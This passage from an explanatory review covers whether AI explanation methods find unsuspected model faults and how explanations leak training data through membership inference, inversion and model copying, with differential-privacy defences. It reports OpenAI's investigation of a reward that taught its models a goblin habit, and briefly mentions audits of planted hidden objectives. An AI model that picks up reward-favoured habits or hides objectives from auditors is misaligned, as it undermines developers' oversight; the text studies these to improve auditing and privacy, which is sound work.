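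Whether a heat map is informative is also partly a matter of opinion. Two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their categories. After discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of coding failures. The evidence that the maps found words that affected the model's choice is firmer. In 60 failures, hiding an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

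This method is useful for diagnosing known faults, but it can't help with a fault that nobody has noticed. To use it, somebody must already know that the answer was wrong, where it went wrong and what the model should have written instead.

### The goblin investigation

Developers can also trace a fault without any explanation method. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published in April, describes why its models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. The investigation went as follows:

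1. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, this didn't seem alarming.
2. With GPT-5.4, the habit became more noticeable, and the team checked where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. This works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.
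3. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.
4. This didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, so the team tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, which suggested that the habit had spread from one setting to the other.
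5. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins. It also led the team to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.

OpenAI thinks the habit grew through a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of those answers mentioned goblins, and later training used model-written answers as examples to imitate. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

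The team counted words, compared reward scores and searched the data. The account mentions no saliency maps, training-data attribution or readings of activations. The team's evidence for where the habit came from is strong, but OpenAI does not describe the most direct test, which would be to train the same model again without the reward.

### When counting outputs and inspecting data is enough

Counting worked because the fault was a word that anyone could search for, common enough for employees and users to notice, and concentrated in a group of responses that OpenAI could easily pick out. OpenAI also had the training answers and their reward scores, which an outside auditor would not normally have.

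Counting words might have revealed the habit even if nobody had suspected it. A program that compared how often every word appeared in the outputs of two versions of ChatGPT would probably have listed "goblin" among the unusual increases. The same approach could catch a model that sometimes answers in the wrong language.

Faults are harder to find when the outputs look right. The horse classifier's answers gave no sign that it relied on a tag, although a developer could have found the tag by looking through the training photographs. The problem was harder to spot in the pneumonia records, because they didn't mention the intensive care that made asthma look protective. A table of death rates by illness could have shown the pattern, but not whether a particular neural network had learned it.

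It is sensible to start with counts and data searches, which take little effort, and then turn to explanations when the symptom can't be counted or the model may be getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. Explanations are also worth trying when a search produces too many possible causes to test.

### The defenders' replies

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the 2022 results from Adebayo's team partly reflect poor measurements. To judge whether saliency maps could warn of an unknown fault, Adebayo's team had measured how similar the maps of faulty and sound models looked on images without the signal. They took high similarity to mean that the maps gave no warning. Cardozo's team applied this measure to an invented, perfect saliency method and to pure noise. The perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the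 measure barely distinguished them.

The original scores are also weaker evidence against the saliency methods than they seem. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity under the 2022 study's own rule of thumb. The maps of faulty and sound models did differ, but perhaps not in a way that would make anyone suspect a tag.

Cardozo and colleagues then tested whether the explanations contained any evidence of the fault. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the signal. A separate program was trained to tell the two kinds of model apart using explanations from 70 of each. It was right 71% to 89% of the time on the remaining models, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the explanations were for pictures without the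 signal.

Explanations can therefore contain evidence that people can't see, and better software might find it. But the program had learned from 70 models with the fault it was built to detect. A developer whose model has an unknown fault has no such examples, so using the program is closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering a fault.

Defenders can also object that looking at explanations one by one is a poor way to find faults. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of film-review sentences. A model trained on the rest did no better than chance on test sentences with that word. Fewer than 3.3% of sentences revealed the fault, so someone who checked the explanations for 20 random sentences would have at most a 49% chance of seeing one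 that did.

A person can survey thousands of explanations at once by grouping similar ones, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue borders on the aeroplane pictures. Idahl and colleagues consider this approach promising, and neither Adebayo study tested it. Newer methods may also do better. Reading activations helped AI agents in the hidden-objective audits, although researchers had planted that fault too.

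The replies give good reason to think that explanations can reveal unsuspected faults. They don't show that a developer with explanations finds more such faults than one who spends the same time counting outputs and reading data.

### An experiment on discovery

To make that comparison, organisers could give teams a set of models without saying whether any were faulty. Half would be sound, and the rest would have faults like those in real products, such as a hospital tag, a group of people missing from the data or a reward that favours a verbal habit. Idahl and colleagues recommend planting faults that look natural, so that nobody can spot them by glancing at the data. The organisers would also have to confirm that each faulty model had learned its fault, for instance by showing that it does much worse on the original data.

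Every team would get the model, its training data and the same amount of time and computing power. The control group would use only ordinary tools, such as word counts, data searches and error rates for different groups of people. A second group would also have explanation methods. A third would unknowingly receive explanations from a different model, because a strange-looking map may make people suspicious whether or not it is accurate. The teams would choose which inputs to examine, since giving them examples that contain the fault would reveal much of the answer.

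To succeed, a team would have to name the fault and describe a test that confirms it. The organisers would also count false alarms on the sound models. Afterwards, they could repeat the exercise with new teams who are told what to suspect, to measure separately how well explanations help confirm a suspected fault. If ordinary tools found 30% of the faults and explanations raised this to 50%, the organisers would need roughly 90 independent attempts in each group to detect the difference reliably.

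Studies should report results for each type of fault, because an average could hide large differences. Explanations may well help most with faults like the hospital tag, where the answers look right, and least with faults like the goblins, which anyone can find by counting words.

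## How explanations reveal training data

If the lender explained a refusal by showing the past borrowers who most influenced the model, the applicant would see those borrowers' financial records. Even an explanation that shows nobody's record, such as a list of attribution scores or a counterfactual, may let an outsider work out whether a particular person was in the training data.

### Explanations that contain training records

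Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how many records such explanations would give away. They trained small models, ranked the training records by their influence on each prediction, and assumed that users would see the top one, five or ten. Then they submitted every training record as a query and checked whether it came back as part of its own explanation. It often did, because a record usually has a strong influence on the prediction for that same person:

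| Training data | Top 1 shown | Top 5 shown | Top 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 diabetic hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| 2,000 people from the US census | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |

An outsider who gets a record back knows for certain that it was in the training data, because these explanations contain nothing else.

Unusual people were often at greater risk. Children under ten made up only 0.2% of the hospital patients, but when users saw the top five records, the explanations revealed every one of these children. Koh and Liang had used the same hospital data to show that a handful of children can dominate a model's predictions about other children. Such records are useful to a developer because of their influence, which also makes them likely to appear in explanations. The census results were more mixed. Explanations revealed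 40% of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, compared with 21% of everyone, but only 16% of Black people and 1% of people under 20. Shokri and colleagues point out that almost nobody under 20 had a high income, so the model could predict young people's incomes from age alone and didn't depend much on any one of them.

The team also tried to recover records without already having any. Random queries worked badly because the same few peculiar records influence almost every prediction and kept appearing in the explanations. After 1,000 random queries, with ten records shown each time, the team had less than 2% of the photographs. They then wrote a program that calculates how a recovered record affects the model and queries only inputs on which that record has no influence, so that a different record has to appear.

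This program can recover roughly as many records as the data has features. Each photograph consisted of 2,048 numbers, and the program recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs. The census and hospital data had only 104 and 127 features, and it recovered about 92 and 81 of the 2,000 records. For those datasets, submitting each recovered record as the next query often worked better, and the resulting chain could reach groups of around 170 to 230 people. These training sets were small. As the hospital and census sets grew, the share of records recovered fell, but the number of people exposed rose.

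Counterfactuals can contain real records too. Some methods search the training data for a similar person who got the result the applicant wanted. One version of DiCE returns that person's record. NICE copies the person's values into the applicant's record one at a time until the decision changes, and sometimes ends up with a complete copy. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that on census data, a NICE counterfactual exactly matched 0.76 training records on average, and one from this version of DiCE matched 1.2. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 people used to predict reoffending, the averages were 3.0 and 3.5. An average above one means some people had identical records, which makes it harder to tell whose record a counterfactual is.

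Methods that only adjust the applicant's own numbers produced almost no exact matches with the training data. Staff found the income of 50,000 in the lender's notice this way, so the notice is safe in this respect.

### Membership inference from gradients

When an explanation contains no records, an outsider has to infer who was in the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has somebody's record and wants to know whether the developers trained the model on it. The answer alone can be sensitive. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) describes a model that predicts the best treatment for a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in its training data can conclude that the patient has the disease. Membership in the lender's training data would also reveal that someone had borrowed money from it. The problem is older than modern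 machine learning, and Shokri and colleagues cite a successful attack from 2008 on pooled genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health and other organisations.

These attacks are possible because a model with many internal numbers can fit its training records more closely than it fits new ones. It then tends to give more extreme probabilities for people in the training data, and an explanation can reflect this. Suppose a lender's model turns its score into a probability of repayment, $p$, with the standard logistic formula. The gradient for feature $i$, which measures how much the probability would change if that feature changed slightly, is

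$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = w_i\,p(1-p)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 when the probability is 0.7, but only 0.0099 when it is 0.99. With weights of 0.5 for income and −1.0 for missed payments, the gradient is (0.105, −0.21) for the uncertain case and about (0.005, −0.0099) for the confident one. Every number in the explanation is 21 times smaller, so small numbers are a clue that the model may have seen the record before.

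They are only a clue, because a model can also be confident about an easy case it has never seen. A formula with two weights can hardly treat its training records differently from similar new ones, so an attack on it would probably fail. A neural network with a million weights has much more capacity to memorise them.

Shokri and colleagues reduced each explanation to one number, which they called its variance:

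$$\text{Var}(g) = \sum_i (g_i - \bar{g})^2$$

where $g_i$ is the explanation's score for feature $i$ and $\bar{g}$ is the average score. For the two gradients above, the variance is about 0.05 and 0.00011. The attack classes a record as a member if its variance is below some threshold. To choose the threshold, an attacker can train "shadow models", which are imitations of the target trained on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into the imitations, and can see which threshold separates them best. With three shadow models, the attack did nearly as well as with the best possible threshold.

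Half of the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack on gradients beat guessing on two of the six datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
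| Small photographs, 10 classes | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| US census | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

The models trained on diabetic patients' records and census data had memorised little, and did almost as well on new records as on their training records. No attack worked on them, with or without explanations. The photograph models had memorised a lot, but gradients vary so much between pictures that their variance wasn't a useful signal of membership, meaning whether a picture was in the training data. In experiments with synthetic data, the link between gradients and membership was almost absent below about 100 features and appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000. More rounds of training also made the attack more accurate, because the model overfitted more.

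Leakage also depended on the type of explanation. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation leaked in much the same way as plain gradients, though generally somewhat less. Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. The evidence for LIME is limited, however, because it is slow and the team tested it only on models trained on 1,000 records. On the shopping data, the attack on plain gradients also failed at that size. The Texas data is the only case where an attack worked on gradients but failed on LIME.

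Shokri and colleagues don't regard this resistance as a clear advantage. They argue that if a model has memorised a person's record, a good explanation of its decision about that person should reflect that memorisation. LIME and SmoothGrad query the model on altered inputs that may be unlike any real record, and the model's behaviour on those inputs may have little to do with what it memorised.

### Distance to a counterfactual

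A counterfactual can give a similar clue. Training tends to push the boundary between approval and refusal away from the training records, so a person in the training data may need a larger change to get a different decision. Suppose models trained without an applicant's record would approve them if they earned 10,000 more, but the lender's model would approve them only if they earned 25,000 more. The lender's model was then probably trained on that record.

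Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this idea into an attack that needs only one counterfactual for each person. The attacker trains shadow models without the person's record, measures how far from the person these models' counterfactuals usually are, and checks whether the real model's counterfactual is at an unusual distance. The researchers tried three ways of generating counterfactuals. SCFE, which Wachter and colleagues proposed, uses gradients to look for a small change that flips the decision. GS searches at random around the person. CCHVAE trains a second model to generate realistic people and searches among those.

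They reported two measures of success. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. The other measure is the share of members the attack finds when its threshold is strict enough to accuse only 1% of non-members wrongly. Guessing would find 1% of members. The table gives both for each combination:

| Dataset | SCFE | GS | CCHVAE |
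|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 0.499; 1.6% | 0.510; 1.0% | 0.507; 1.3% |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 0.583; 1.4% | 0.503; 3.7% | 0.679; 5.13% |
| Diabetic patients | 0.505; 1.1% | 0.505; 1.6% | found no counterfactuals |

The census and hospital results are close to guessing. The HELOC results for GS show why researchers need both measures, because an attack can fail on most people and still expose a few of them with some confidence. The attack found nearly four times as many members as guessing would, even though its AUC was 0.503, about the same as guessing.

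In the strongest result, with CCHVAE on the HELOC data, an attacker who tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would correctly flag about 51 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members, so about 84% of those flagged would be members. But if only one candidate in a hundred was a member, the same attack on 100,000 people would flag about 51 members and 990 non-members, so only about 5% of those flagged would be members. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone's data was used in training.

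This result also contradicted the original idea, because members were closer to their counterfactuals than other people were. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the second model caused this, since models that generate realistic data tend to produce examples close to their own training records. If so, most of the leak came from the software that generated the explanations rather than from the lending model.

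The distance attack was less successful when Babaei and colleagues repeated it on four datasets with different counterfactual methods. Its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.51 on three datasets, including HELOC, where the AUC with SCFE was now 0.472. On COMPAS it reached 0.652 with one version of DiCE and 0.572 with SCFE, and stayed at about 0.5 with the other two methods. The teams may have trained their models differently, which could matter because these attacks work better when a model overfits. Babaei and colleagues didn't retest CCHVAE, which gave the strongest original result.

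Babaei and colleagues also tested an attack that never queries the model. The attacker collects counterfactuals a company has given to many users and checks whether a person's record is unusually close to them compared with similar people's records. A company that limits each user to one counterfactual could still be exposed this way if users share theirs. The attack's AUC was 0.60 to 0.69 on COMPAS but only 0.49 to 0.53 on the three larger datasets. The researchers suspect that realistic counterfactuals are riskier because they resemble the training data. But the highest AUC came from SCFE, which had returned no training records.

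Average scores like these can miss direct disclosure. The version of DiCE that returns real people's records had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.62. The test used randomly chosen members, most of whom had probably never appeared in the counterfactuals, but the method still disclosed the records of the people who did appear.

### Surrogates that leak more than the original

A company might publish a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to show people roughly how its model works without giving them access to it. The tree can reveal more about the training data than the model does. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2022) reported in *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers* that surrogate trees increased privacy exposure, and a later study by the same team gives detailed results.

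In *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025) trained neural networks and random forests on census, bank and synthetic data. They used TREPAN to build a decision tree that imitated each model, then ran three membership attacks on both the model and the tree. For a neural network that sorted bank customers into good and bad borrowers, one attack identified 25% of the training records through the network and 72% through the tree.

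Part of this increase came from the attack naming more people as members. For every 100 members, it found 25 and wrongly named about 7 other people when it attacked the network, but found 72 and wrongly named about 39 when it attacked the tree. The share of named people who were members therefore fell from 79% to 65%. The bank result was also unusual. The attack found a larger share of members with the tree in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but the difference was ten percentage points or more in only six. The share didn't change in two comparisons, and it fell from 90% to 83% in one. These results also assume that the attacker has a slightly altered sample of similar data, an assumption the researchers consider unrealistic.

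TREPAN probably leaks because it fits its tree to an expanded version of the original training data, so the records can affect the tree directly as well as through the model it imitates. A large tree may also have branches that describe only a few people. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) notes that overfitted surrogate trees leak even more.

Models that are readable by design aren't necessarily safer. Naretto and colleagues also trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data. On the census records, the attack that worked so well on the bank's surrogate found 77% of the members through the tree, 67% through the random forest and 53% through the neural network. On the bank records, it found 67% through the tree and 80% through the random forest. A company should therefore test each tree before publishing it.

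### Reconstructing the record behind an explanation

In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record, while in model inversion the attacker tries to recover all or part of one they don't have. That record may come from the training data, like the photographs that Shokri's team recovered, or it may belong to the person affected by the decision being explained.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, showed that an applicant's Shapley values can reveal the applicant's own data. The attack is easy to follow with the lender's formula. The refused applicant's report gives income a share of −0.5 and the missed payment a share of −1.0, but leaves out the underlying facts. For a formula that only adds its terms, each share is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

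$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i) \quad\text{so}\quad x_i = \bar{x}_i + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

An attacker can submit a few invented applications and work out from the replies that income has a weight of 0.5 and an average of 5. The applicant's income must then be 5 − 0.5/0.5 = 4, or 40,000. In the same way, the share of −1.0 corresponds to exactly one missed payment.

Complex models don't allow such exact calculations, so Luo and colleagues trained a program to estimate the facts from the shares. They attacked explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM, using six real datasets and four types of model. With 100 queries and a sample of similar data, they recovered the customers' private values to within about 10% on average. Without any such sample, they recovered at least 30% of the features, to within 14% on average.

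To do this, the attacker has to get hold of somebody else's explanation. Luo and colleagues suggest this could happen if a customer posts it on social media or a company sends it to an outside service for analysis. Some reports already print the facts next to the shares, so the attacker has nothing to reconstruct. The danger is that people treat a report without the facts as harmless and pass it on freely.

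The applicant may never have been in the training data, so a model that has memorised nothing can still leak their information in this way. A lender's promise to protect past borrowers therefore doesn't protect current applicants.

Explanations can also reveal a fact that the model never received. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes experiments in which Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from attribution scores. This worked even after they had removed race and sex from the data, because other features were correlated with them.

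### Copying the model

Thirteen of the 25 studies are about model extraction, in which an attacker builds a copy of the model. For a linear model, a single gradient gives the attacker every weight. In a test with handwritten digits, Milli and colleagues needed 10 queries to build a copy with 95% accuracy when the model returned gradients, and 1,000 when it returned only labels.

Copying a model mainly harms the company that owns it, but it can also put training data at risk, because an attacker can query the copy as often as they like without anyone noticing and use it to prepare membership or inversion attacks. A copy doesn't necessarily contain everything the original memorised. For example, the lender's two weights are enough to copy its formula perfectly, but they reveal almost nothing about any single past borrower.

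### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Researchers often call an attack "black-box" if the attacker can't see inside the model. Oksuz and colleagues think this hides important differences, because one black-box service may return only a decision while another also returns a full gradient. They classify attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation:

| Source of the explanation | Example for the lender |
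|---|---|
| The service returns it | The attacker applies for a loan and reads the notice |
| The attacker derives it | The attacker submits many similar applications and works out which facts matter |
| Somebody else's explanation leaks | A refused applicant posts their notice online |
| The attacker has privileged access | A contractor who debugs the model can see influence scores |
| The company has published an explanation of the whole model | Anyone can download a surrogate tree |

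Luo and colleagues needed the service to answer their queries and then needed somebody else's report to leak. Naretto's attacks need neither, because an attacker can copy a published tree and attack it at any time. Some attacks work even if a company gives no explanations, because the attacker can compute them from the model's decisions.

### How much the explanation adds

Most models leak something through their predictions alone. To find out what an explanation costs in privacy, researchers need to know how much better an attack works with the explanation than without it. Oksuz and colleagues define this marginal leakage as

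$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

where $M$ is a measure of how well the attack $A$ succeeds, $o$ is the model's ordinary output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. If an attack finds 5% of members with an explanation and 4% without it, the marginal leakage is one percentage point. Only the explanation may differ between the two tests.

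Few published results meet this standard, because researchers who add an explanation often change the attack as well. Oksuz and colleagues single out a 2022 study by Anli Yan and colleagues as one of the cleaner comparisons. Yan's team trained copies of image models with and without explanations, and the explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points on four image datasets. But the study measured harm to the model's owner, not to people in the training data.

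Nine studies in the review deal with membership, and at least three of them include something close to the right comparison. Their results differ widely:

- Shokri and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the model's loss on a record. To calculate the loss, the attacker needs the model's probabilities and the correct answer.
- Han Liu and colleagues (2024) used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measured how quickly the model lost confidence. The AUC was 0.915 to 0.931, far above any of the counterfactual attacks. But a version that chose the parts without an explanation also did much better than older attacks, so the explanation deserves only part of the credit.
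- Ezzeddine and colleagues (2026) attacked a model trained on recordings of brain activity. Adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

Liu's attack also worked with LIME and SmoothGrad, which had seemed safe in experiments by Shokri's team. The attacker in those experiments looked for signs of membership in the explanation itself, while Liu's team used the explanation to guide further queries. A failed attack therefore shows only that one way of using an explanation didn't work. According to the review, the DeepLeak study of 15 explanation methods found that properties such as an explanation's sensitivity predict leakage better than the type of method does.

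Several well-known results don't isolate marginal leakage. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared their attack with attacks that use the model's loss, but didn't test what a counterfactual adds for an attacker who already has the loss. Naretto and colleagues came closer by attacking the original model and the surrogate separately, but they didn't test an attacker who can query both, who might do better than with either alone.

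The privacy risk of an explanation also depends on what else the service reveals. An explanation may add nothing if the service already gives exact probabilities, but it could be the attacker's best source if the service only tells people "approved" or "refused". The lender gives only a decision, so it can't assume that Shokri's reassuring result applies to its notices.

Direct disclosure doesn't require such a careful comparison. If an explanation reveals a past borrower's finances, it is responsible for almost all of the leak, because a loan refusal alone doesn't reveal them. Such a disclosure is much stronger evidence of harm than the small average advantages in most of the counterfactual experiments.

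### What is known about language models

Nearly all this evidence comes from images and tables of personal data. The attacks in the 2026 review also cover graphs and sensor readings, but none targets a language model. Oksuz and colleagues list explanations of text and language models among the research gaps.

Direct disclosure would still be a problem, however large the model. Methods like the one Berdoz and colleagues developed look for the training passages behind a model's text, and a service that showed users those passages would publish them. This may not matter for a public web page, but it would for a private conversation or a medical letter.

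It is harder to predict how well membership attacks would work. The gradient attack's success depended strongly on overfitting and the number of features, and it differed between shopping records and photographs, so results from models with a few hundred features are a poor guide to models trained on trillions of words.

A person's name in a written description of a model's activations could come from the user's prompt or from memorised training text, or it could be invented, which is common in these descriptions. A developer with access to the training data could search for the name, but an outsider would have to guess its source. Researchers could measure the risk by training a model on documents about invented people, then asking attackers to identify those people with and without the descriptions. The difference between the two success rates would be the extra leakage caused by the descriptions.

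## Can a model be explained without exposing its training data?

An explanation exposes nobody in the training data if it would have been nearly the same without any one person's record. In credit scoring, "missed payments lower the score" easily meets this standard because it is based on thousands of past borrowers, so removing one would barely change it. "These three borrowers resembled you and defaulted" cannot meet it, because the explanation consists of three people's records.

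### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns this standard into a mathematical guarantee. Let $M$ be a procedure that takes in a dataset and releases something, such as a statistic, a model or an explanation. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

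A smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. The parameter $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, which is zero in the simplest version. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a person's record as without it.

This guarantee limits every attack. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour borrowed from the lender can become at most 73% sure. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members. The strongest counterfactual attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues identified 5.1% at the same false-positive rate. The guarantee would have ruled out that result if it had also covered the second model that generated the counterfactuals.

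To get the guarantee, the procedure has to add randomness. Suppose the lender wants to publish the share of its past borrowers who defaulted, counting each default as 1 and each repayment as 0. With 1,000 borrowers, replacing one record moves the average by at most 1/1,000. The lender can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise has to be the largest possible effect of one record divided by $\varepsilon$:

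$$b = \frac{1/n}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1,000 records, the noise scale is 0.001. If the true share is 0.300, the published figure will be between 0.297 and 0.303 about 95% of the time. With only 10 records, the scale is 0.1, and the published figure will be off by more than 0.3 about 5% of the time. A true share of 0.3 could then be published as a number below zero or above 0.6.

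The noise added for differential privacy therefore leaves broad summaries usable but obscures explanations that rest on a few records. For example, four children's records dominated Koh and Liang's hospital model. A developer needs to know how much those records matter, but differential privacy hides this.

Repeated releases also weaken the protection. In the simplest accounting, their privacy parameters add up, so a lender that wants a total of 1 across 100 explanations must limit each to 0.01. The noise added to an average over 1,000 borrowers then has a scale of 0.1, the same as for a single release with a parameter of 1 and only 10 borrowers.

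### What an explanation inherits from the model

The lender can protect the model itself instead of protecting each explanation separately. Developers usually do this with DP-SGD, which makes the finished model differentially private. At each training step, DP-SGD limits how far any one record can move the model's parameters, then adds noise to the combined change.

Under the post-processing rule, anything computed from that model alone has the same privacy guarantee, because an attacker who had the model could run the same calculation. If the result revealed more about somebody's record than the guarantee allows, the model would already have revealed it. The lender could therefore give a million explanations computed from the model alone without weakening the guarantee.

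The rule stops applying when an explanation method looks at the private data again. Many of the methods that leaked in earlier experiments do this:

| Explanation | What it takes from the training data | Does private training cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual found by changing the applicant's own income | Nothing beyond the model | Yes |
| The gradient of the model's output | Nothing beyond the model | Yes |
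| Attribution compared with the average applicant | The average | Only if the average is also protected |
| A surrogate tree that TREPAN fits to the original data | Many records | No |
| A NICE counterfactual | Values from a real person's record | No |
| The most influential past borrowers | Whole records | No |

The third row shows a source of exposure that is easy to miss. The lender's attribution scores compare an applicant with someone who earns 50,000, and that figure came from real borrowers' data. Because it is an average over many borrowers, the lender needs to add very little noise to protect them, and only has to add it once. The lender could instead choose a round number without looking at the data.

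Private training also keeps the notice true of the model, because the noise shifts the model's weights before the lender computes the notice. If the lender instead added noise to the finished notice, it might tell the applicant that an income of 47,000 would be enough. With that income, the applicant would score 1.35 and the lender would refuse them again. Accuracy also matters legally, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

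However, the guarantee covers only people in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop someone from reconstructing an applicant's details from that applicant's Shapley values. It also doesn't stop a competitor from copying the model.

### What happened to the quality of explanations

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, studied explanations that use private data. Their method resembles LIME, but it fits its weighted sum to the model's outputs on real records instead of altered copies. It searches for the best weights in repeated small steps and adds noise to each one so that no single record has much effect on the result.

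The error this adds grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{m\,\varepsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the number of records the method consults. Ten times as many records allow about ten times the privacy for the same accuracy.

The researchers used large datasets, including records of about 1.5 million people from a US census survey and 8.8 million film reviews. On the census data, the extra error was 0.00026 with a privacy parameter of 0.1 for each explanation, and 0.0057, around 22 times as large, with a parameter of 0.01. On the film reviews, with the parameter at 0.1, the five most important words included on average 3.9 of the five that LIME chose, but only 2.6 of the five chosen by another standard method. This test used the reviews' true labels in place of a model's outputs. On 12,156 photographs of faces, the explanations looked meaningful only when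 the parameter was above about 0.07.

These are good results for a single explanation, but they use far more data than most lenders or hospitals have. Privacy loss also accumulates with each explanation. Simply adding the losses for 1,500 explanations at 0.01 each gives 15, which is almost no protection. More careful accounting gives a lower total, and Patel and colleagues reduced it further by reusing earlier explanations. If a new query was very close to an old one, the system returned the old answer, with no further privacy loss. Otherwise, it started its calculation from the most suitable earlier explanation, which took fewer steps and so added less noise. Most of the privacy loss came from roughly the first 100 queries.

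After 4,500 explanations, the system stopped using the private records and based new explanations on those it had already released. Under the post-processing rule, it could do this indefinitely, but the new explanations were less accurate.

This noise protects the records the method consults, but the model can still reveal its training data through its outputs. Patel and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the training procedure produces a model that labels everything +1 if a particular person is in the data and −1 if they aren't. Almost any accurate explanation of that model would reveal whether the person was in the data. Patel and colleagues' method gives the training data some protection, but the guarantee weakens as the method consults more records. A lender that wants a useful guarantee for its training data therefore also needs private training.

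Private training had a much more visible cost. The researchers trained neural networks on 35,000 film reviews and 8,510 faces with different privacy parameters:

| Privacy parameter in training | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 51% |
| 2 | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | 81% | 80% |
| No privacy guarantee | 83.6% | 84.3% |

They then explained why the face models had all mistaken one picture for a happy face. For the model with a privacy parameter of 0.5, the important pixels were scattered at random. With weaker privacy, the explanation began to highlight the area around the lips. Explanations were worse under stronger privacy partly because a model that is close to guessing has no sensible pattern to explain. But the explanations of the most private model also fitted it less well, because its behaviour was too erratic for a weighted sum to describe.

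The accuracy figures come from 2020, and private training has improved since. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) used DP-SGD to train an image model that reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 94.8% without protection. Small models should lose less accuracy. The lender's formula has two weights, and the lender could fit them to data from thousands of borrowers, so the noise would probably hardly change the formula.

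### Reducing leaks without a guarantee

Many companies won't accept a less accurate model, and they may not be able to retrain the one they have. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried to make explanations leak less about the training data without changing the model. They tested 15 explanation methods on three collections of small images, including one of traffic signs.

Ben Hmida and colleagues first built a stronger membership attack. The attacker trains an imitation of the target model, collects explanations of images that were and weren't in the imitation's training data, and trains a program to tell the two apart. The program uses only the explanation, not the model's answer or confidence. They report that explanation methods with default settings leaked up to 74.9% more than earlier attacks had shown.

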